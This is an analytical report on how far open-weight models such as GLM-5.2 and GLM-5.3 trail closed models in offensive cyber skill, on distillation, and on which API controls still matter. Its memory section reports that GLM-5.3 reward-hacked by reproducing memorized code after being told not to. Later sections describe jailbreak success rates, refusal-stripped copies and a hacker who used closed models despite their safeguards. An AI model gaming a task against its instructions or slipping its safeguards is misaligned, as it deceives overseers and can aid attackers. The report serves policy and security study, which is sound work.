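On a second, internal test of 100 exploitation tasks, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. Researchers working with GLM-5.3 also found exploitable flaws in a browser, in wireless and graphics drivers, and in software for network devices. Most of this work did not test the model alone, so it is better evidence of what a skilled person can do with the model's help than of what the model can do by itself.

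Both companies have reasons to present GLM-5.3 as strong. Z.ai is advertising its product. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues for restricting access to this kind of skill, and that argument is easier to make if open-weight models look dangerous. CAISI has no product to sell, so its agreement on the ranking is more valuable than either company's scores.

### Memory and cheating

Irregular, an AI security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, each with several interdependent stages. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model. In Irregular's earlier *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 did best on short, self-contained technical tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment, according to The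 Straits Times.

Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 reached its answers. In one set of tests, described in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), the firm planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. It sometimes supplied an early clue and sometimes supported a finding the model had already made. No rule forbade the model from using remembered code.

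The cheating happened in a separate set of tests, in which Irregular explicitly told the model not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced memorized code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. The researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the desired result while ignoring a restriction that the task depends on. Pogorelec does not report it for the three completed attacks, so the headline is no reason to discount them.

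The use of memory matters more for the question of transfer. A model that has memorized the original version of a program has a large advantage in spotting changes to it, even without internet access. It loses that advantage on private code or code written after its training. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on memory this way, so GLM-5.3 is not unusual. The same problem could affect ExploitBench, whose 41 vulnerabilities are public. Z.ai hasn't disclosed GLM-5.3's knowledge cutoff, so outsiders can't tell which of those vulnerabilities may have been in its training data.

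A small student could have more trouble than its teacher. If the teacher's trace recalls a program from memory, the student learns to continue as though it remembered the program too, but it has fewer parameters in which to store code and may invent it instead. A student trained to detect vulnerabilities should therefore be tested on code from projects that neither it nor its teacher has seen, because it could score well on familiar open-source programs even if it failed completely on unfamiliar code.

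### What an open teacher could pass on

K3 lacked the most advanced exploit skills, but it still scored 80% on CyberGym and completed a simulated network attack. If Moonshot did learn from a filtered Claude, the filter didn't keep K3 from gaining these abilities, presumably because debugging, reading unfamiliar code and running commands are ordinary work that no classifier could block without making the product useless.

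A cascade that begins with GLM-5.3 could include the cyber work that a closed model's classifiers are meant to block. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused most openly malicious questions but none of ten exploit-building tasks. GLM-5.3 refused none of the attacks in Irregular's tests. An open teacher can therefore write traces of this work, including the abandoned attempts and the reasoning between commands. Shen and colleagues' student models learned much less about coding without such reasoning. With the weights, a distiller could also use on-policy distillation on this material.

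There are reasons to expect a student to fall well short, though. Even GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, builds a complete exploit in only about one in eight attempts on ExploitBench. Building exploits is probably more like programming than school mathematics, and DeepSeek's smallest student lost most of its teacher's programming skill. Training on a small set of traces also depends on the student already having some ability to bring out. GLM-5.2 built no complete exploits in the government tests, and a model that fits on a gaming card presumably has even less ability.

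It is reasonable to infer that GLM-5.3's exploit skill passes to its students, but no evaluation discussed here tested one. The model's Hugging Face page lists three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantised ones, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Those are altered copies of GLM-5.3, and a student might not be listed there.

GLM-5.3-Flash, a 320-billion-parameter model that Z.ai has also published, might be distilled from the larger GLM-5.3. When Anthropic gave Flash public information about two known flaws, it combined the flaws into a working exploit. According to Kumari, this took eight hours of model time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. If Z.ai trained Flash on GLM-5.3's traces, this would be the first sign that exploit skill survives distillation into a model less than half the size. The shared name doesn't establish that Z.ai did so, because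 it could just as well have trained Flash directly on the same security tasks.

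## How long the cyber lag is and which part distillation can shorten

Two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are the subject of the fullest public measurement of the cyber lag, which AISI published in July 2026. AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and web security, which it sorts by the experience a person would need:

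| Level | Experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could include older models, and gave each model five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels, although with only eight expert tasks, the test could easily miss a real difference at that level. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. The same models matched each other when AISI ran all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task.

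The second kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks on its own. On The Last Ones, the 32-step company network, each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so on average it got only as far as Opus 4.5. AISI trusts this comparison less because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

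The release dates give GLM-5.2's lag on each test:

| Test | Closed model matched | Its release | GLM-5.2's release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 131 days, or 4.3 months |
| The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 16 June 2026 | 204 days, or 6.7 months |

AISI reports this as four to seven months. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had given six to ten.

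The headline figure understates V4-Pro's lag. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had never led on cyber skill, so its lag on that test was at least seven months. However, AISI did not adapt its setup to get the most out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

### What the runs cost

Open models were also cheaper to run. A full 100-million-token run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. AISI also compared costs on the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

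| Pair | Closed model, per task | Open model, per task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so what an actual user pays may differ.

The price of output tokens overstates the cost of such runs. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives GLM-5.2's prices as $4.40 per million output tokens, $1.40 for new input and $0.26 for input the service has already processed. At the output price, 100 million tokens would cost $440. AISI's $46 is 46 cents per million, which is possible at these prices only if at least four fifths of the tokens were input the service had already processed. An agent rereads its own record at every step, and the service charges the lower input price for what it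 rereads.

Exploits for real software cost more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and says he is not a cyber expert, points out that an exploit like this is only one step in an attack. The attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious website.

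### Other estimates

CAISI, which is part of NIST, tested GLM-5.2 separately and reached a similar result in an assessment released on 17 July (NIST, 2026). It downloaded the weights, ran them on its own cloud servers, and checked the setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

CAISI combines several benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates test difficulty and model ability. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to 10 in 11. GLM-5.2 scored close to Opus 4.6 on cyber, as it did on AISI's narrow tasks. Its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and CAISI's unpublished software-engineering test also put it well below Opus 4.6. Estimating GLM-5.2's cyber skill from its coding would therefore have overstated its cyber lag.

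Estimates for its successor, GLM-5.3, differ. CAISI put it about four months behind the leading US systems in September, and Barry put it six to seven months behind on 16 October.

Barry uses Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, an index that combines results from many cyber benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the index predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

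where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The fitting procedure looks for the values of C that bring the predictions closest to the real scores. With an invented α of 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and one that is eight points more capable scores 69%. Eight points was also the average distance between the best open and closed models on Epoch AI's general index in early 2026.

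Epoch AI's general index includes almost no security tests, so the researchers added 34 cyber benchmarks. They also scaled the Cyber ECI to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so it can show how far apart two models are in cyber skill but not whether cyber skill is improving faster than mathematics.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured how long human experts take to complete cyber tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, and that open models trailed by about 5.7 months. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* identifies the open model as GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2.

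| Evaluator | Open model | What the test covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research | GLM-5 | Length of cyber tasks | 5.7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | 4.3 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | 6.7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber benchmarks | About 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tests | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 |

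### Why the figures differ

Some of the disagreement over GLM-5.3's lag may come from counting back from different dates. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, planned to publish the weights about two weeks later. Counting back CAISI's four months from late August gives April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. Counting back Barry's six to seven months from the same date gives roughly February, the time of Opus 4.6. But counting from 16 October, when his estimate came out, gives mid-March to mid-April, which includes Mythos Preview's announcement on 7 April. If Barry counted from October, he and CAISI may have matched GLM-5.3 to the same closed models. Epoch AI counts this way for its general index, so the lag there keeps growing between open releases.

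The lag also depends on the skill being tested. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5 came out in April, so the lag on those skills would be about two months or less. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) offers a likely reason. Models were already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview, and no public benchmark of that skill is hard enough to separate the best of them. They differ much more clearly in their ability to build exploits.

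Evaluators also choose how many tokens a model may use, and this can change a result by more than the whole lag. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The length of task that the best models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the extra tokens were worth

5.7 × log₂(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 10 months

of progress. This is one closed model on one set of tasks. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of the network attack despite a limit of 100 million tokens, so a larger budget doesn't always help. But a user who pays a small fraction of the price per token can afford many more tries, which a comparison at equal token limits leaves out.

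The lag also depends on which closed model it is measured from. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Measuring from a restricted model such as Mythos Preview makes sense if the question is how long defenders had a skill to themselves. The first public model of the same strength is a better starting point for judging what an open release adds to what an ordinary attacker could already get, and it gives a shorter lag.

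The measured lag can depend as much on how lag is defined as on the data. When an open model improves by a large step, it passes several performance levels that closed models reached on different dates. *How far behind are open models* measures the lag from the earliest of those dates. By that method, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was ten months behind on one benchmark, though according to the paper the model itself was closer to the frontier than that.

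### Whether the lag is shrinking

AISI's figures suggest that it is, but the two ranges overlap, and the newer one rests on two models. Other measures of general ability show no steady narrowing. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for early 2026. Raschka's lags on release day go up and down:

| Open model | Lag on the day its weights came out |
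|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

These measures give different results even for the past. R1 has one of the longer lags in Raschka's list, while the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was smallest around R1's release. CAISI (2026) put V4-Pro about eight months behind in overall capabilities, compared with AISI's five months on narrow cyber tasks.

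Mythos Preview is a harder test of the trend. AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend for closed models, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, closed models would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, and open models four to seven months later, between March and June 2027.

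GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview much sooner. Its weights came out less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced, and the two models built complete exploits at nearly the same rate in Anthropic's tests. Fasano and colleagues write that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Lambert is far less worried about the consequences but agrees that GLM-5.3 crosses that threshold "by all measures".

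That phrase is too strong if Barry's estimate refers to the closed frontier of February. GLM-5.3 was also well behind Mythos 5, the more recent version. In a timed test that Z.ai ran itself, GLM-5.3 completed 105 exploit-building tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. Still, open-weight models did follow an unusually large jump in closed models, with about the same lag that AISI had measured for earlier models. The cyber lag has probably shortened somewhat since 2025, but there is little sign that it kept shortening during 2026.

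### What copying an open teacher changes

The best open score on any date is the highest score of any model that anyone can download. Suppose the strongest such model scores 54 on a cyber test, and three students trained on its traces score 50, 40 and 25 (invented numbers). The best open score is still 54, and the date on which an open model first reached 54 hasn't changed, so the lag at that level is the same. Copying an open teacher shortens the lag only if it helps someone build a model that scores higher than the teacher.

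GLM-5.3 is an example of an advance that copying open models can't explain. Neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 built a complete exploit in the government tests, so copying them could not have transferred much of that skill. The skill must have come from Z.ai's own training, a closed model, or both.

Copying can help developers who trail the leading open model more than it helps the leader. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points on Raschka's index, and Amazon Ergo led the American ones with 323. Closed models had reached 323 about three months before they reached 337. A developer in Amazon's position could use Kimi's traces to make up some of those three months. This would not shorten Kimi's own lag, which was 64 days at release, but it would give attackers and defenders two strong open models to choose from instead of one.

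### How it could still speed up the leaders

Distillation can indirectly bring the next open record forward. The best-supported way is to start reinforcement learning from a distilled student, which took Nvidia's 14-billion-parameter model past its teacher in competitive programming. The teacher's reasoning traces saved Nvidia the work of catching up, and Nvidia's own reinforcement learning produced the gains beyond the teacher. If several developers start from the leader's level instead of one, the next record may come sooner. Nobody has shown this happening with cyber skill.

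Developers can also have a downloaded model build training environments for its successor, much as Z.ai's agents did for GLM-5.3. This depends on the model's release, as distillation does, but it isn't strictly distillation because the new model needn't learn from the old one's traces. Cheap copying also saves money and computing that a developer can spend on research, and it pressures the current leader to release its next model sooner. These effects are plausible, but no one seems to have measured them.

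Secret distillation of a closed model would be a more direct route. Graphistry's researchers suggested to Axios that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. CAISI found GLM-5.2 weaker than both models on cyber benchmarks, but one would expect that whether it was distilled from them or built independently by a smaller company. The similar performance that Graphistry reported is also inconclusive, since two companies can reach the same score independently.

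### From a data centre to a desktop

Few people can run the best open models on their own machines. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and GLM-5.2 is built on the same base. CAISI served GLM-5.2 in a format that uses one byte per parameter, on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 data-centre GPUs. The weights alone then take up 753 gigabytes:

| Storage per parameter | Size of the weights | H200s needed (141 GB each) | RTX 5090s needed (32 GB each) |
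|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 1,506 GB | 11 | 48 |
| 1 byte | 753 GB | 6 | 24 |
| Half a byte | 377 GB | 3 | 12 |

These are minimums because the model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Compressing the model to half a byte per parameter may also make it less capable. In practice, the one-byte version needs a server with eight H200s. At an assumed rent of $3 per GPU-hour, that costs $24 an hour, or about $17,500 for a month of continuous use. A company or an organised criminal group could easily afford this. Someone working alone could rent the server for a few hours, but would have to set it up and would leave a record with the company that owns it.

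The wait for a small model of the same strength comes on top of the lag for the large one:

total delay = lag of the best open model + further delay until a small model matches it

For the level of Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks, the first part of the lag is fixed at 4.3 months, because GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026. The second part is the gap between large open models and small ones, which Osman forecast at about 18 months for general ability. Epoch AI's 2025 figures suggest a gap of only 3 to 9 months, since they put small models 6 to 12 months behind the closed frontier and the best open models about 3 months behind it. Only the second part varies in the table.

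| Further delay to a small model | Small model arrives | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | December 2027 | 22.3 months |
| 9 months | March 2027 | 13.3 months |
| 3 months | September 2026 | 7.3 months |
| None | June 2026 | 4.3 months |

The first two dates are illustrations rather than forecasts, because neither Osman nor Epoch AI measured cyber skill. The third date had already passed when Barry published his estimate, and nobody appears to have reported a desktop model at that level. If distillation cut the further delay from 18 months to three, the total would fall by two thirds, but even perfect, instant copying could not bring it below 4.3 months.

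Distillation is quick, but a student usually scores lower than its teacher, as SERA-32B did. If a small student keeps three quarters of its teacher's score, it needs a teacher that scores 60 to reach 45. Some of the further delay therefore comes from waiting for a stronger open teacher, which depends on how fast the leading developers advance. The rest depends on how much ability a small model can hold.

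Evidence about the cyber skill of small models is thin. Epoch AI mentions a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to show off Mythos Preview. If this holds up, small models are already useful for one part of the work, and defenders could run many of them in parallel. But recognising a flaw is only a small part of attacking a network, and Anthropic had already publicised these flaws. GLM-5.3-Flash built a working exploit, but at one byte per parameter its weights would fill ten gaming graphics cards. The 32-billion-parameter students of open agents can run on one card when compressed, but their developers tested them on coding and command-line work. No study appears to have estimated when desktop-sized models reached a given level of cyber skill, as AISI did for large models.

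### How much of the narrowing is due to distillation

No study has isolated distillation's share of the fall in the lag from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. The cleanest test would be to train the same base model twice with the same amount of computing, once with other models' traces and once without, and run AISI's tests on both versions. Without that experiment, outsiders would need to know how the leading open models were trained. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists the training data and methods specific to GLM-5.2 as undisclosed. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's gains to extra reinforcement learning, which suggests that distillation was not their main cause, if the company's account is complete.

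The timing does not fit well with the simple explanation that copying shortened the lag. R1's release made traces easy to obtain in January 2025, yet AISI measured the longer lag in models released between that month and September, and the shorter lag only in 2026 models. Copying could still explain the change if R1's traces taught mathematics and short programs, which are of limited use in a long attack, and good open teacher models for agents came later. But larger models, more computing and better reinforcement learning also arrived in those months, and any of them could have produced the same change.

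## Which API controls still matter after a comparable open release

Ten days after Z.ai published GLM-5.2, Uren (2026) made the strong version of the security claim in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He considered the dispute over Anthropic's limits on access to Claude Mythos pointless by then, and called trying to keep dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He argued that governments should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing public and private systems, to prepare for a world where everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

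Uren's main evidence is a criminal case. OALABS Research obtained the working files of a hacker who had used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to help him break into at least 14 companies. The hacker was not very skilled and his instructions were often vague, and Claude supplied much of the technical work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, but he still got what he wanted. Uren believes the hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally, but cites no test of this.

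The case is good evidence that ordinary hacking doesn't need the newest frontier model, and that the controls on those two models did little to stop one persistent user. It is much weaker evidence about Mythos. In June no open model came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Uren acknowledges that his own example of an open model, Kimi K2.5, was worse than the closed models of its time at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that attackers can't simply ask an open model to run a whole campaign. His headline was about two months early for Mythos Preview, which GLM-5.3 roughly matched at the end of August. GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos 5.

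Saxe's argument in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* depends less on which model is strongest. He thinks the main restraint on attackers was logging. They could use fake accounts to coax a closed model into helping, but the company kept records, so if it later caught them, defenders could learn their methods and targets. A hacker who runs GLM-5.2 privately on eight H200s leaves no such record. Saxe expects criminals to start selling access to privately hosted open models, much as they already sell malware. He would give defenders the best closed models, even if some attackers also get access. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, he had already argued against restricting Mythos.

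Anthropic responded in September in its analysis of GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues write that the company always expected the skill to spread, so it gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders first, through Project Glasswing, to let them find weaknesses before attackers had a similar model. On this view, the restriction was meant to give defenders a head start, and the fact that it was temporary doesn't count against it. Anthropic and Uren agree that comparable open models were coming, but disagree about whether the months before the first one were worth having.

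All three have interests in the matter, though of very different sizes. Uren writes a newsletter on security policy and used to be an analyst at an Australian think tank. The edition with his argument also pointed readers to a sponsored interview about Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for improving the security of open-source software. Saxe invites readers to pay for his newsletter and doesn't name his employer in the post. Anthropic has the most at stake, because GLM-5.3 competes with Claude and the weak safeguards on GLM-5.3 make Anthropic's stronger ones a selling point. Sundararajan, an assistant professor at IIT Delhi, sees a wider conflict of interest. She warns in *Black October* that AI companies, many of which plan to go public, could end up selling both the means of attack and the defence.

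### The controls one at a time

The table separates skills that people can already download from skills that only closed models have.

| Control | Skill that an open model already has | Skill that only closed models have |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Stop casual users, while others switch models | Slow attackers down but let some through |
| Identity checks | Stop only people who can't get an open model running | Keep out most people the developer hasn't vetted |
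| Monitoring and bans | Catch only attackers who stay on the service | Deter careful attackers and leave evidence |
| Hidden traces | Protect almost nothing | Make copying harder |
| Staged access | No head start remains | Gives defenders time |
| Withdrawal | Sends users to the open model | Ends access |

Someone who runs a model privately can leave out the classifiers and get past its trained refusals fairly easily. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the technique. Kumari reports that Anthropic also altered a copy of the model, and that the copy's refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% on one set of harmful requests and 2% on another. Several developers published altered copies within days of the launch.

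According to Anthropic, the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. That is encouraging, but Anthropic was testing its own product. One of the attacks also requires the model's weights, which nobody outside Anthropic has, so it failed because Claude is closed, not because of its safeguards. Other closed models did worse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A universal jailbreak gets around a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. The developer of a closed model can at least fix such a weakness for every user at once.

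Once attackers can download a skill, blocking it on closed models mainly inconveniences defenders, as it did Hugging Face during its breach.

Uren argues that legitimate security work and crime produce similar requests, so nobody can tell them apart without knowing the user's intent. This is an argument against classifiers, but it is also the best argument for identity checks, which supply some of the missing context. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their best models for security exploits. Anthropic's allegation of 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests that identity checks can fail on a large public service. A programme with a short list of known members is presumably harder to enter under a false name, but neither kind of check affects someone who downloads GLM-5.3.

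Saxe's claim about monitoring is plausible for professional criminals and spies, who have a lot to lose and can afford a server. But monitoring did not deter the hacker in Uren's case, who left a record of more than 1,000 sessions with two American companies. OALABS learned his name because he had edited his CV on a hacked server he was using for attacks. In Uren's account, neither company's monitoring helped identify him.

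Open models don't remove monitoring entirely either. A reader who replied to Saxe suggested that attackers might not have taken up DeepSeek's V4 models because large models are hard to set up and the outside companies that host them might be monitoring their use. If so, Saxe's warning applies in full only to people who have their own hardware or buy from the black market he predicts.

Monitoring also gives the public evidence of misuse. Saxe cites two Anthropic reports, one on criminals who used Claude to hack and another on a spying campaign run largely by AI. Anthropic could write them because the attackers used its service. No company will be able to write a similar report about a private copy of GLM-5.3, so outsiders will learn less about misuse as more of it moves to open models.

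Hiding a closed model's reasoning traces makes the model harder to copy, but it doesn't restrain hackers, who get the same help either way. A developer who wants to train a student model to GLM-5.3's level can use GLM-5.3's own traces, so hiding the closed model's traces protects only the capabilities it has beyond that level.

An API provider can withdraw a model, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it suspended Claude Fable 5 worldwide after Washington decided to block foreign access to it. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reports that the suspension raised doubts about the reliability of American AI services and gave Chinese rivals an opening. Customers whose work needed Fable 5 had no substitute, while those who could manage with GLM-5.2 had a reason to switch to a model that nobody can monitor or withdraw.

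### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried staged access with its open model GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safety controls, and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people changed or used the model once the weights were released. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with near-frontier cyber skills.

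Altered copies appeared so quickly that stronger refusals were the least durable protection Z.ai could add during the two-week delay. Any lasting benefit had to come from repairing software. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, in software that includes the Linux kernel. But it published that figure the day it announced the delay, so those flaws had already been found. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers.

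The delay was also too short for outsiders to check the model publicly before the release. Baptista and Chen noted at the announcement that nobody had independently verified Z.ai's scores, and CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were released. If the assessment had shown that the model was more dangerous than Z.ai thought, it would have been too late to stop the release.

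### What the head start was worth

Anthropic had about ten times as long, since it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, nearly five months before the GLM-5.3 weights came out. Anthropic says that defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but no outside body appears to have checked that count. The count also covers flaws found rather than repaired, and users are safer only after they install a repair.

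The share of flaws that defenders repair matters more than the number. Suppose an attacker uses an open model to look for weaknesses in a program and picks k of the flaws that it could have found before the repairs began. If defenders have repaired a share r of those flaws, and the attacker's picks are random, then

chance that at least one flaw still works = 1 − rᵏ

If an attacker picks ten flaws at random and 90% of the flaws have been repaired, the attacker has a 65% chance of finding one that still works. If 99% have been repaired, the chance is about 10%. These numbers are invented, and the formula probably overstates the attacker's chances, because similar models may tend to find the same flaws first. The example still shows why 10,000 is hard to interpret without knowing how many flaws remain.

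Defenders would probably have found some of the 10,000 without Mythos Preview, using models that everyone could buy, and a fair test would also account for that. Still, to be worthwhile, the head start only had to delay attackers while defenders did useful work, and the controls on Mythos Preview kept a model of its strength off the open market for most of five months. Uren's argument gives no reason to think those months were worthless.

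### Firefox and Chrome

Developers often publish a security fix in public code before it reaches users, so an attacker can study the fix to learn about the flaw while users are still exposed. Exploiting this interval, called the patch gap, used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 had changed that.

The six Firefox exploits that cost about $1,000 each came from this test. The model built them in an offline sandbox without human input, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Each exploit could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a particular web page. iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that the exploits covered every Firefox release between 17 September and 26 October, and that the model took 12 to 48 hours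 on each.

The six successes out of six were not independent. According to iXBT, every exploit also relied on the same unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after Epoch reported it. The test therefore gives little idea of how often the model would succeed against a version without it.

Epoch's attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending, a hundred times the price of one Firefox exploit. Bogaart and colleagues caution that better prompting or a stronger model could change this. Restricting Mythos Preview did not protect Firefox users in October, because anyone with $1,000 could download GLM-5.3 and attempt the same work. If a stronger closed model could break Chrome and downloadable models could not, restricting the closed model would still protect Chrome's users, but Epoch's result doesn't establish whether a stronger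 model can.

Epoch advises software developers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which has little to do with API controls. Firefox released updates about once a week during the test, and the model needed two days at most, so even weekly updates can leave an attacker several days before the fix arrives.

### Black October

So many serious security problems became public within a few days in the second half of October 2026 that people in the field called the month "Black October". Sundararajan's account in the *Indian Express* starts on 17 October, when a researcher reported weak keys behind the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. On 21 October, the PHP Foundation announced two critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that reportedly runs on around 70% of websites. The same day, GitLab fixed a maximum-severity flaw in its software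 development platform, and hackers compromised a version of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models. Governments issued alerts, and some agencies took their websites offline while they repaired them, according to IBTimes UK's *'Black October' Alert*.

None of these reports shows that an open-weight model found or exploited any of the flaws. The role of AI is clearest for PHP, where the models were closed. Two groups found the PHP vulnerabilities. The AI company Calif used OpenAI's frontier models under the Patch the Planet programme, and Google's security company Wiz used in-house models. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible, but nobody had made one work.

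Attackers exploited some of the flaws. *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, a review by the security company Hacktron, mentions a campaign that broke into 24 firewalls through the PHP vulnerabilities. The researchers who uncovered it found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's servers but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. Hacktron found no public reports that anyone had exploited the most severe GitLab flaw, and nobody has confirmed any misuse of the certificate keys. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* makes the general point that a newly disclosed vulnerability doesn't mean an attack has taken place.

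Hacktron also measured how long AI models take to adapt the PHP exploit to a new target. Frontier models did it in hours, and the open models in the test never managed it. Hacktron sells security services and expects the gap to narrow, and a different choice of open models might have changed the result. Still, the tested open models lacked this practical attack skill about two months after the release of GLM-5.3, which suggests that controls on closed models still matter.

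The PHP episode gives weaker support to the case for a head start, because early access to a model helps only if maintainers can keep up with the vulnerabilities it finds. Defenders with the best closed models found the vulnerabilities first, as Anthropic argues they should, but details of the exploit leaked before the PHP Foundation had a repair ready. Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the disclosure. Cloudflare's chief executive said the number of attempts rose from thousands before the leak to millions after it. Volunteers did much of the repair work, and the first repairs left out older versions of PHP.

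One earlier attack may have a stronger link to open technology. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But open-source agent software can run on a closed model, so the attack may not have used an open-weight model.

### Whether an open Mythos would have been "more or less fine"

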